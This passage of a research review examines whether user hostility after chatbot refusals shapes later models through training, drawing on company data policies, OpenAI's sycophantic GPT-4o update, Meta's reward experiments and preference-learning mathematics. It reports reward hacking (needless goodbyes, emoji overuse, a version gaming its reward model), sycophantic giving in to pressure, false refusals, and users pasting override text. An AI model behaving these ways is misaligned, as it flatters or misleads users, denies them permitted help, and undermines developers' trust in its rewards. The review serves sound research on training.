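A field experiment on Reddit recorded actual hostility towards chatbots instead of ratings. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people who had recently posted a toxic comment that moderators removed to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. The chatbots told people that they had behaved badly, which makes them a rough stand-in for a moralising refusal, although they weren't refusing requests.

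In the first wave, the chatbots opened by asking about the removed comment, with questions like "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many participants became defensive or found them condescending. The researchers judged 29% of the conversations to be hostile, counting dismissiveness and attempts to manipulate the chatbots as well as swearing. For the second wave, they made the chatbots more casual and less focused on the comment, and the share of hostile conversations fell to 11%.

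The change of manner may have helped, but several other things changed too. The second invitation proposed a general talk about how people behave on Reddit, whereas the first mentioned the removed comment. The prewritten opening message was also different. The waves ran at different times, and OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the underlying model during the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot within each wave, but not to the waves themselves.

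The participants probably differed too, because about 20% of those invited accepted in the first wave and only 9% in the second. If everyone who accepted went on to chat, every 1,000 invitations would have produced 200 conversations in the first wave, 58 of them hostile, and 90 in the second, about 10 of them hostile. That is about 48 fewer hostile conversations and 62 fewer non-hostile ones. If the milder invitation mainly failed to attract people who wanted to argue about their removed comment, hostility could have fallen this much without any effect from the chatbot's manner.

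Foote and colleagues found that people with a more toxic posting history were much more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so who accepts matters a great deal. They also noticed that participants who felt judged often left quickly or turned hostile. The chatbot's manner therefore plausibly has some effect, but the drop from 29% to 11% does not measure that effect.

The chatbots stayed calm, and users who tried to provoke them tended to get bored and give up. Talking to a chatbot had no measurable effect on how toxic participants' Reddit comments were over the following month, whether or not the conversation had been hostile. One irritating exchange may therefore do little to change how someone behaves elsewhere, although a long series of refusals could have a different effect.

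### What people do after a refusal

Users seldom respond to a refusal with immediate abuse, even when they strongly dislike it. On Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with normal replies. Yet in the 2023 logs, most of which came from the same site, the odds ratio that Zeng and colleagues found implies that about 97% of refusals were not immediately followed by a flagged message. Treating votes against refusals as a sign of anger would therefore greatly overestimate how angry users were.

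Refusals probably cause some of the hostility that follows them. Randomised experiments show that refusals cause frustration, interviewees describe anger at particular refusals, and flagged messages are more common after refusals in the logs. But no known study has randomly varied an assistant's refusals and then counted the insults in users' next messages, so the size of the effect is unknown.

There is even less evidence about whether users change tactics after a refusal. No known study has taken a sample of real refusals and counted how many users left, accepted the answer, reworded the request, added context or insulted the assistant. Researchers have often used simulated users instead. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* reported that repeated identical refusals end with the user escalating or stopping, but a language model played the users, and the researchers set the emotional course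 of each conversation in advance. The simulated user had to show growing blame and frustration, then challenge the assistant directly, and finally close with fatigue or detachment. This is a reasonable way to test how assistants cope with angry people, but it can't show that refusals make users escalate or stop, because both were part of the design.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) includes simulated users with the opposite temperament. One of its prompts has the simulated user respond to a refusal by asking again with a more obviously innocent purpose, without complaining. This helps test whether an assistant recovers from a false refusal, but it doesn't measure how many real people would be so patient.

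A count of real rewordings would also need a baseline, because people reword requests even when the assistant has already answered them. In one example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a user asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, received some, and sent the same request again with the word "best" added. If researchers counted such messages only after refusals, they would mistake ordinary persistence for a reaction to being refused. They would need to measure how much more common rewording is after a refusal than after other replies to similar requests.

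Users who leave may also change tactics on another service. If the interviewee who moved to Gemini reworded the request before sending it there, it would appear in Google's logs only as a new user's opening message.

Context that a user adds after a refusal is hard to interpret, even with the whole conversation available, because the assistant often needs it. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it declined. If the woman with the cleaning products had repeated her honest reason instead of inventing a job as a safety inspector, the log would still contain a refusal followed by a justification, and a reader could not tell from the text whether the justification was true.

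## Do companies train on these conversations, and what happened when they did?

Large American AI companies train on users' conversations by default, at least for their consumer products. OpenAI and Meta have reported that when they used people's reactions to help train their models, the models became more popular by some measures but also developed bad habits, such as flattery and needless goodbyes. This evidence bears on the last two steps in the loop, in which logs enter training and training changes the next model. Neither company tested whether refusals had made the logs more hostile.

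### What the companies' rules allow

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear to train on chats with their consumer chatbots by default, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). King and colleagues read 28 of the companies' documents, including privacy policies, help pages and notices inside the chatbots. They used the versions in force in May 2025 and took account of a later change at Anthropic.

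The researchers had the least evidence for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. They relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot warning that Amazon might review and keep conversations to improve its services, including AI models.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI let users opt out, but King and colleagues found no clear way to do so at Meta. They listed Google as offering an opt-out in one place but not in another. All six companies seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Retention periods for ordinary chats varied. Google's default was 18 months, or three years for chats that human reviewers had read.

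Long retention could delay the feedback loop. A company could use reactions to one model's refusals to train a model several generations later, when the refusals that provoked them may have disappeared.

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had opted in. In August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that everyone would have to choose whether to allow training, and gave existing users until 8 October. Under the new default, recorded in Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), Anthropic may train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The change covered only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic doesn't use deleted chats for future training.

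Anthropic promised that one benefit would be harm detectors that flag fewer harmless conversations. If that works, logs with many wrongly flagged requests could make the next system less restrictive, whereas people who worry about a spiral of suspicion expect it to become more restrictive.

### Exceptions for rated and flagged chats

A user who opts out can still send a conversation into training by rating a reply. The table below compares the 2026 rules at the three companies that describe them most fully. It draws on Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the version of that page for business customers, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

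| Can the company train on it? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Yes, if the training setting is on | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Chat that the user rates after opting out | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, the feedback and up to 24 hours of chats |
| Incognito or temporary chat | No | No | No |
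| Business customer's chat | Not by default | Not by default | Separate terms apply |

Even if the woman with the cleaning products had opted out of training at OpenAI, pressing the thumbs-up button would have given the company permission to use the entire conversation, including the insult and the false claim to be a safety inspector.

The exception also affects which conversations a company gets. From people who have opted out, it can train mainly on chats that someone felt strongly enough to rate. The same is true of many business customers. Anthropic may train on a business chat if an employee rates it, although the customer can disable the rating buttons. OpenAI collects such feedback from companies that build products on its models only if the account owner has switched it on. Rated chats are therefore unlikely to be typical, and they may well contain more gratitude and more anger than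 other chats.

Conversations flagged for safety are a second exception. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists them separately from conversations that users have agreed to share. The company may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage rules. Google also uses chats for protection, with help from human reviewers, even when a user has turned "Keep Activity" off. OpenAI makes a narrower exception for sessions in its Daybreak programme for sensitive cybersecurity work.

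A conversation could therefore make a product stricter without changing the assistant itself. If a user responds to a false refusal by pasting in text meant to override it, and the system flags that text, it might be used to train a detector that blocks similar messages in future. Anthropic doesn't specify in these rules what triggers a flag, so it is unclear whether an insult alone could do it.

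Microsoft applied similar rules to the version of its Copilot app that it replaced in August 2026, though the new app has its own terms. Under the old terms, Microsoft trained on consumer chats by default but left out several groups, such as people under 18, people who hadn't signed in, and users in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea. Users could opt out of training, but not human review when the company suspected a violation of its code of conduct. An older Microsoft announcement, *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, says the company's models can learn from pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things.

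Meta continuously adds people's interactions with its AI to its training data, so no single date separates one model's logs from the next model's. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would extend this practice to the European Union. It also treats business conversations differently from how OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a customer writes to a shop and Meta's AI answers, Meta may use the customer's messages and feedback to improve its AI.

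### What permission doesn't reveal

These rules cover what a company may do with a conversation, but they don't specify which messages it uses, how it filters them or at which stage of training it uses them. If the user in the cupboard conversation had agreed to training, the company could train the model on a human reviewer's correction of its first reply, or it could reward the model for its last reply, in which it gave in to a lie.

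Google, which gives one of the more specific descriptions, says its reviewers judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for future models to learn from. That would weaken the loop, because the user's anger would matter less than the reviewer's opinion of the reply. But Google reviews only a subset of chats and doesn't say how it chooses them. If complaints make a chat more likely to reach a reviewer, hostility would still influence which refusals get corrected.

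Most of the filtering the companies describe is meant to protect privacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft mention removing or obscuring personal information, which would not remove insults. Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality content and applies safety safeguards. Its labels can include a text's sentiment, so it could find angry messages, but it doesn't say whether it discards them, keeps them or gives them extra weight.

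The best evidence therefore comes from cases in which a company has described its own training.

### OpenAI's thumbs-up reward

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Together they made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please, and it encouraged impulsive decisions.

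OpenAI had good reasons to use ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to like replies that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards agreement. This is an informed judgement, but the update combined several changes and OpenAI didn't report results for the same update without the ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

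Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted favourably.

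Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The same kind of feedback had therefore helped both to train the model and to approve it, which made the tests a poor check on the reward. They would also be a poor check on a model that had learned to give in to pressure, because users who got their way would probably rate it well.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

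The quick reversal shows that a company can withdraw a bad update before its effects carry over to the next model. However, restoring the old model doesn't erase the conversations people had with the new one, and OpenAI didn't say in its explanation whether it had excluded them from later training. It also didn't report whether the update had changed how often the model refused requests, so the episode is evidence that the feedback loop can make a model more appeasing, but not that it changes refusals.

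### Meta's heart reward

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of a user reward much better. They trained three versions of the same Meta model that differed only in the weight given to a reward model that predicted heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

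Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, so the researchers added examples with hearts until they made up 10% of the reward model's training data. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. Every reply without a heart was labeled zero, so a good answer that got no reaction had the same label as one that angered the user. The reward model's input could still include anger from earlier in the conversation, because it covered up to ten previous turns.

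The last three columns of the table below come from fixed sets of test prompts. The safety column shows the share of replies that broke the safety rules.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
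| 0.3 | 128 | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

The largest weight produced 28% more hearts than the baseline. The smaller weight produced 9.7% more, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from less than one extra heart per 100,000 replies to about 19. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

Users in the heaviest-weight group gave more hearts to a model that was in some ways worse. Its tone became bubblier, its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to say goodbye for no reason, and one user who kept typing gibberish got a cheerful farewell every time. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one.

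Researchers call this reward hacking. The model raised its score by copying something that tended to accompany hearts instead of what had made users happy. It had learned both what users like and when they give hearts. Complaints could mislead a model similarly. If users mostly complain late in difficult conversations, a reward model might learn to give low scores to any reply that resembles the end of one, even a good answer.

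With the smaller weight on hearts, safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points and false refusals fell by 1.1 points. With the larger weight, violations rose by 1.3 points and false refusals fell by 0.3 points. We might expect larger changes, since people rarely put hearts on refusals. Tripling the weight also made neither change larger, which is odd if the heart reward was causing them. Han and colleagues gave no margins of error for these rates, so the differences could partly be noise.

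The changes may have been small because of how they handled adversarial feedback. They left most of it in the reward model's training data, partly because they worried that heavier filtering would introduce its own biases. They also used a safety reward as a counterweight. It was based on experts' judgements of replies to harmful requests, so hostile users couldn't easily distort it.

However, the safety reward scored replies only to a separate set of adversarial requests, while the heart reward scored replies to live users' prompts. On a borderline request from an ordinary user, the model had to apply what it had learned about safety from the adversarial set. The experiment suggests that a company can train on users' reactions without a collapse in refusals, so long as it trains on safety at the same time. All three versions were trained with the safety reward, so we can't tell what would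 have happened without it.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated cycle in which Meta trained a model on users' conversations and then gave the new version to users. The model plays AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and tested them mainly on staff and contractors. It released the next eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025 and trained them using conversations with the public.

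The researchers aimed for engagement and measured its breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much active users used them). An engaging character isn't the same as a useful assistant, and people who chat with characters for fun may react differently to refusals from people who need an answer. The method is still informative because the researchers explain how conversations with one version helped train the next.

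Nie and colleagues first filtered conversations for privacy and safety, then removed very similar prompts and capped each character at 3% of the sample. Removing similar prompts would also reduce copied override text, such as the many copies of the DAN template in the 2023 logs. They don't specify whether their safety filter removed insults.

Trained annotators then read the selected conversations and judged the latest reply. They always marked whether it was a false refusal and whether it was a stock phrase that the model kept repeating. They also ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and rewrote poor ones. So the company could notice a false refusal even if the user didn't get angry, and anger at a justified refusal didn't automatically count against the model. But the annotators saw the earlier conversation, so the user's mood may still have influenced them.

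The researchers trained the main reward model on the annotators' rankings and used smaller models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They treated continuing as a sign of satisfaction, but their definition also counts a user who immediately answers a refusal with an insult, or who rewords the request three times, so this signal alone could reward a reply for starting an argument.

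The researchers gave real users' prompts to one or more candidate models, which wrote several new replies to each. The reward model scored these replies, and the best one became an example for the next version to imitate if its score was high enough. So the next version didn't learn by copying the replies users had originally received, including refusals. The researchers then did a short round of training to fix urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning guided mostly by the annotators' preferences.

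Each new version had to pass automated tests and withstand testers' attempts to make it misbehave. It then went through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of users in each group. Once it was live, its conversations became material for the next version.

### Fewer false refusals, and a failed version

Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. False refusals fell from more than 20% to less than 5% of replies to public users' prompts. On internal test conversations, they rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20%.

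Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting because each time a version became too cautious, later ones recovered. Public hostility can't explain the peak in versions 5 and 6, which came before the product launched. The researchers attribute such peaks to overcautious safety training and the recoveries to their own labels and monitoring. The self-correction therefore depended on people looking for false refusals and on a company that wanted fewer of them.

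Changes in what users asked might also explain part of the fall on public prompts. The researchers sampled prompts from live traffic, and users who were repeatedly refused on one subject may have stopped raising it. The sampled prompts would then become easier to answer even if the model's refusal policy stayed the same. The smaller improvement on internal conversations fits this explanation, but it could equally mean that the internal tests were harder.

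Version 12 was the exception, leaving breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reducing depth by 2.9%. Before release, the reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on public users' prompts, when the usual range for successful versions was 50% to 65%. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. The model had learned to score very well in one kind of conversation without appealing more to real users, and it used far too many emojis.

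The team now treats a very high score as a warning and aims for about 60%. That limit is a rule of thumb from a handful of releases, though the three versions that followed it restored growth in engagement. Version 12 also shows that the main reward model could fail even though it was trained on the judgements of trained annotators, so replacing users' reactions with expert judgements doesn't remove the problem.

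Another experiment tested whether it matters which model's logs are used for training. The researchers further trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Logs from different versions can therefore produce successors that behave differently, which the feedback loop requires. But newer conversations also differ in topics and users, so the earlier model's behaviour may not fully explain the difference.

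### Why user signals were a poor target

Nie and colleagues looked at using the predicted user signals as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and decided against it. In a small study, predicted thumbs-ups and continued chats mostly agreed with the annotators' preferences. Under the pressure of direct optimisation, however, four biases made them too easy to exploit:

- **Late rewards.** Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model preferred long answers to questions. Some of the people whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted a chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused, and this reward would discourage exactly that.
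- **Happy endings.** Thumbs-ups clustered at the end of conversations, where compliments and good wishes are common. The researchers compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- **Different habits for different uses.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between, say, romantic roleplay and image generation. A reward model could predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
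- **The mood of earlier turns.** The reward models paid too much attention to signs of the user's satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

The fourth bias is the most relevant to hostile users. If a reward model has learned that angry conversations rarely end in a thumbs-up, it might give a low score to any reply after the insult in the cupboard conversation, even a careful and accurate one. If the assistant's own false refusal had caused the anger, that low score would be contamination. Nie and colleagues found the bias but didn't report what caused users' moods, so we can't tell from their work how much of the bias came from refusals.

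Comparing several replies to the same message controls for the user's earlier mood, which rating single replies does not. The researchers eventually stopped training the model to maximize predicted thumbs-ups and continued chats directly. They used these predictions only as extra scores when choosing which candidate replies the next version would imitate.

Old conversations can affect a new model in ways other than through the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could not favour replies containing them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the model was imitating its own earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts.

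Refusals might spread in the same way. If a prompt contains two refusals, a model may be more likely to refuse again, and training could strengthen the habit even when the reward doesn't favour it. The researchers tested this only with emojis, but they listed stock refusals among the phrases their model overused. They wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training examples and prompts, and repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%.

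## How could a hostile message change what the next model learns?

The effect of a hostile message on the next model depends on how the company uses the conversation in training; an insult in the data doesn't by itself make the model ruder, stricter or more submissive. Comparing two replies to the same angry user cancels out much of the user's mood, but with a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, training can treat that mood as a judgment of the reply. The mathematics and published training recipes show which effects on the next model's refusals are possible, but not how large they are in commercial products.

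### Insults as context

In imitation training, the loss measures how poorly the model predicts each word of an example. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word, so an unexpected word produces a large loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Developers normally mask the user's words, which means leaving them out of that total.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), for example, a model learned from recorded conversations, but only the assistant's reasoning, text and tool calls counted towards the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model, the first trained on every assistant reply in a conversation and the second only on the last. For the second version, however, the developers also cut each long conversation into as many as five examples that ended at different replies.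 Either version could therefore have learned from the refusals in the cupboard conversation as well as from the final list of gases.

Masking isn't universal. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a popular open-source training tool, describes defaults that depend on the data format. If the developer has already split the data into prompts and answers, the tool masks the prompts. If the data are plain lists of messages, it trains on all of them, including the user's, unless the developer turns on a setting that limits training to the assistant's messages. A developer who used raw chat logs and left that setting off would train the model to produce the users' insults.

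Some researchers think masking the user's words completely is a mistake anyway. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on the prompt and the reply. In 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the best result came from giving the prompt some weight. The best weighting beat ordinary masking by an average of 6.55%, but this probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of 35 weightings after seeing the scores. They also trained on curated instructions instead of logs of real conversations, and their benchmarks didn't test whether a model picks up its users' manners.

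Developers of simulated users deliberately train models on the user's words. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained models to write the human side of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. It added a marker for the end of each conversation so the simulator also learned when people leave, which ordinary assistant training ignores. A simulator trained on arguments about refusals would give the next assistant bad-tempered simulated users to train with, even if the company masked every insult when training the assistant.

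Masking also doesn't stop an insult from affecting the reply, because the loss for each word of the reply depends on that word's probability given everything before it, including the insult. If the logs contain many conversations in which the assistant gave in after abuse and few in which it answered the same question immediately, training could make the model more likely to answer that question after abuse than without it.

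### When the assistant answers in kind

If a model swore back at its users and the company trained the next model on those replies, masking the users' messages would not help, because the new model learns to produce the assistant's words.

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), the linguists Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper tested how ChatGPT handles verbal abuse. They transcribed five real arguments over parking from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the argument so far and asked for the most plausible response by one of the speakers. They scored ChatGPT's responses and the real ones for insulting phrases, rude words, use of "you" and length.

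ChatGPT was less rude than the people, mainly because it swore less. It relied more on sarcasm and other implied insults, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones. Its rudeness rose by about one point every 15 turns, which is slow on a scale where "idiot" scores three points before the adjustment for length. But some responses were extreme. In one, ChatGPT had a speaker threaten to scratch another's car with a key.

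Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that sustained rudeness in a conversation can override a model's safeguards. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because nobody was insulting ChatGPT. The researchers asked it what an angry person in a car park would plausibly say, so an accurate answer would get ruder as the argument got ruder. They say they didn't ask ChatGPT to reproduce the human conversations, but they also didn't test how it responded as itself. At some points ChatGPT asked them to confirm that the material was for academic work, so its safety training hadn't stopped working entirely.

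The researchers also cite an earlier study by Quan and Chen, in which ChatGPT responded to rude prompts by engaging less than usual rather than by being rude. If that is typical, logs of hostile conversations contain more flat or evasive replies than abusive ones, and a model that imitated them would learn to be less helpful to angry people. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that, according to OpenAI, the parking study used GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The study's results may therefore not apply to the assistants that produce today's logs.

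A company can avoid the problem by having a new model write new replies to the logged messages, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta. The company then needs a way to decide which of those replies are good.

### Why a bad mood cancels in comparisons

Preference training starts from two replies, y₁ and y₂, to the same conversation, x. Suppose that the judge preferred y₁. In the standard method, called the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is

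−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Now suppose that the reward model takes a penalty of c(x) points off every reply in a hostile conversation. The penalty depends only on the conversation, so the gap becomes

(r(x, y₁) − c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) − c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and the penalty disappears. If the replies scored 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the first was 73%. After a penalty of three points they score −1 and −2, and the chance is still 73%. The loss is unchanged too, so this kind of training neither teaches the penalty nor corrects it.

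The penalty also cancels in the next stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, includes a proof that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the conversation. Under the usual limit on how far the assistant may drift from its starting point, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

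π(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π(y | x) is the reply's probability before this stage and β sets the strength of the limit. A shared penalty multiplies every reply's value by the same factor, exp(−c(x) / β). That factor drops out when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1. Real training only approximates the best policy, and large differences in score between conversations can make it less stable unless the developer corrects for them.

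A user's anger therefore can't teach a model trained this way that every reply in the conversation was bad, but it can affect which reply wins a comparison. A judge who has just read an insult may prefer an apology to a plain answer, and a user who is tired of arguing may choose whichever reply gives in. The praise that Liu and colleagues saw for replies that complied with improper requests reflects such a preference, which doesn't cancel out when replies are compared.

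Anger can also affect which conversations the company samples. Suppose judges prefer an apologetic reply to a plain one 30% of the time in calm conversations and 70% of the time in hostile ones. If 10% of the sample is hostile, the apologetic reply wins 34% of all comparisons. If 60% is hostile, it wins 54%. A reward model that couldn't tell the two kinds of conversation apart would switch from favouring plain replies to favouring apologetic ones, even though the judges' preferences in each kind hadn't changed.

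A reward model that recognised hostility could learn both preferences separately, and then the mixture would matter much less. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a related result, that if no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which replies the developer sampled.

### How a single rating turns anger into a penalty on refusals

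A thumbs-up or a heart applies to one reply, so there is no second score to subtract. Suppose, in an invented example, that users approve of 60% of replies in calm chats and 20% in hostile chats, and that refusals do as well as other replies in each setting. Suppose also that 70% of refusals occur in hostile chats, compared with 10% of other replies.

| | Share in calm chats (60% approval) | Share in hostile chats (20% approval) | Overall approval |
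|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% |
| Other replies | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% |

A reward model given only the reply would attribute a difference between conversations to the replies themselves, and learn that refusals are 24 percentage points worse. It would apply that gap everywhere, even when a calm user asked for something the assistant ought to refuse. The gap also wouldn't cancel in reinforcement learning, because the assistant could get a higher score by answering a request instead of refusing it.

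Refusals may cluster in hostile chats because earlier refusals provoked the users, or because hostile users ask for more things that the assistant should refuse. Only the first explanation fits the proposed feedback loop, but both would push the next model towards refusing less in the same way.

A reward model that reads the whole conversation up to the reply could correct for this. It would learn to predict 60% approval in calm chats and 20% in hostile ones, for refusals and other replies alike. In any given chat, refusing and answering would then get the same score.

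The correction can fail for several reasons:

- **The anger may not be in the text.** Someone who met three refusals yesterday may start today's conversation politely but be quicker to press the thumbs-down button.
- **The model may not see enough of the conversation.** If the developer shortens the input, an insult from early in a long argument could be missing.
- **The data may contain too little overlap.** If nearly all refusals occurred in hostile chats and nearly all other replies in calm ones, the reward model would have almost no examples that separated the effect of refusing from the effect of anger.
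- **The model may learn a cruder rule than the data allow.** "Refusals score badly" is simple and predicts ratings fairly well, so training may settle on it before it finds the more accurate rule about mood.

The reward models that Nie and colleagues trained made the opposite error by giving the user's earlier mood too much weight. This error matters even when the developer compares several replies to the same message, if the reward model lowers the scores of some replies more than others. For example, it might score a refusal after an insult especially low because it resembles the worst-rated conversations in the training data.

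It makes sense to correct a rating for anger that came before the reply, but not for anger that the reply caused. If a calm user asks a harmless question, receives a refusal, and then swears and gives a low rating, the rating is a fair complaint about the refusal. A developer who labelled the whole chat as hostile and raised the rating would discard evidence of a false refusal.

### How a threshold brings the penalty back

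Even if a reward model is trained only on comparisons, the company can use its scores in another way that treats hostile chats differently. For example, when Nie and colleagues chose new replies for the next version to imitate, they used the best reply to a message only if it reached a fixed score.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and two candidate replies score 1.5 and 0.5 in a calm conversation. In a hostile conversation, two equally good replies each lose a point and score 0.5 and −0.5. The better reply ranks first in both conversations, but only the calm one produces a training example. According to *Poolwise* (2026), a shift shared by all replies to a prompt doesn't affect pairwise comparisons or the choice of the best reply, but it changes which replies pass a threshold used for all prompts or rank in the top fraction of the whole collection.

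The size of that shift may be close to arbitrary. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that if people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, their choices provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Similarly, a judge who chooses between two replies to an angry user never compares them with replies to a calm one. The reward model still scores both, and a threshold applies the same cutoff to them even though the scores may not be on the same scale.

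Nie and colleagues had this problem, though not specifically with hostile users. Their reward models gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. When the researchers selected difficult prompts by lowest average score, roleplay and romantic chats were overrepresented fourfold. They switched to selecting prompts where the scores of different replies varied most. A penalty that lowers every reply's score equally doesn't affect that variation. For example, subtracting 1 from scores of 1.5 and 0.5 gives 0.5 and −0.5, which are still 1 point apart.

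Conversation length could also act as a stand-in for hostility. In the 2023 logs, insults and threats were more common late in conversations, so a threshold that excluded many long conversations would tend to exclude hostile ones too, even if insults had no effect on the reward model's scores.

The effect on refusals of losing those conversations is harder to predict. If the best replies in them were mostly justified refusals, the next model would be trained on fewer refusals and might become more permissive. If they were mostly good answers to people whom the old model had wrongly refused, the next model's training would lack the most useful examples. In the cupboard conversation, a careful answer after the insult would show how to recover from a false refusal, but a threshold could discard it because of the insult.

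A developer could subtract each prompt's average score before applying the threshold. However, *Poolwise* reports that in tests with one reward model, this centring made the selected replies less helpful and less likely to follow instructions strictly. Some prompts do get better replies than others, and centring removes that information along with any unfair penalty.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes a threshold that varies with the prompt. Labellers can reject every candidate, which lets the reward model learn how good a reply has to be in each context. For example, they may demand more precision from a factual answer than from a story. This would solve the problem if labellers held replies to angry and calm users to the same standard. If reading insults made them more lenient or more severe, the threshold would shift too.

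### Flagged chats and safety classifiers

These routes all involve training the assistant itself. Hostile messages could also affect the assistant through a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe. In the system Nie and colleagues describe, safety classifiers could reject prompts and replies during live chats, and they also screened the conversations that Meta sampled for training.

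Anthropic's rules allow it to train safety models on flagged conversations. If many of those conversations became heated because of false refusals, a classifier trained on them could overestimate how dangerous a topic is. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about toxic gases, and that ten of them mean harm and paste in text meant to override the assistant's restrictions. The assistant wrongly refuses 200 of the others, and 20 of those paste in the same kind of text. If the company labels all 30 conversations as attacks, the topic looks three times as dangerous as it is. If a stricter assistant wrongly refused 400 people and the same share reacted this way, the company would label 50 conversations as attacks, and the topic would look five times as dangerous as it is.

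A classifier trained on those labels might flag ordinary questions about toxic gases. This would change the next assistant only if the company used the classifier in training, not just to block messages before they reach the assistant. The company could penalise the assistant for answering flagged requests, which would directly encourage refusals. Or it could remove flagged conversations from the training data. That would remove refusals as well as answers, so the next assistant could refuse either more or less often.

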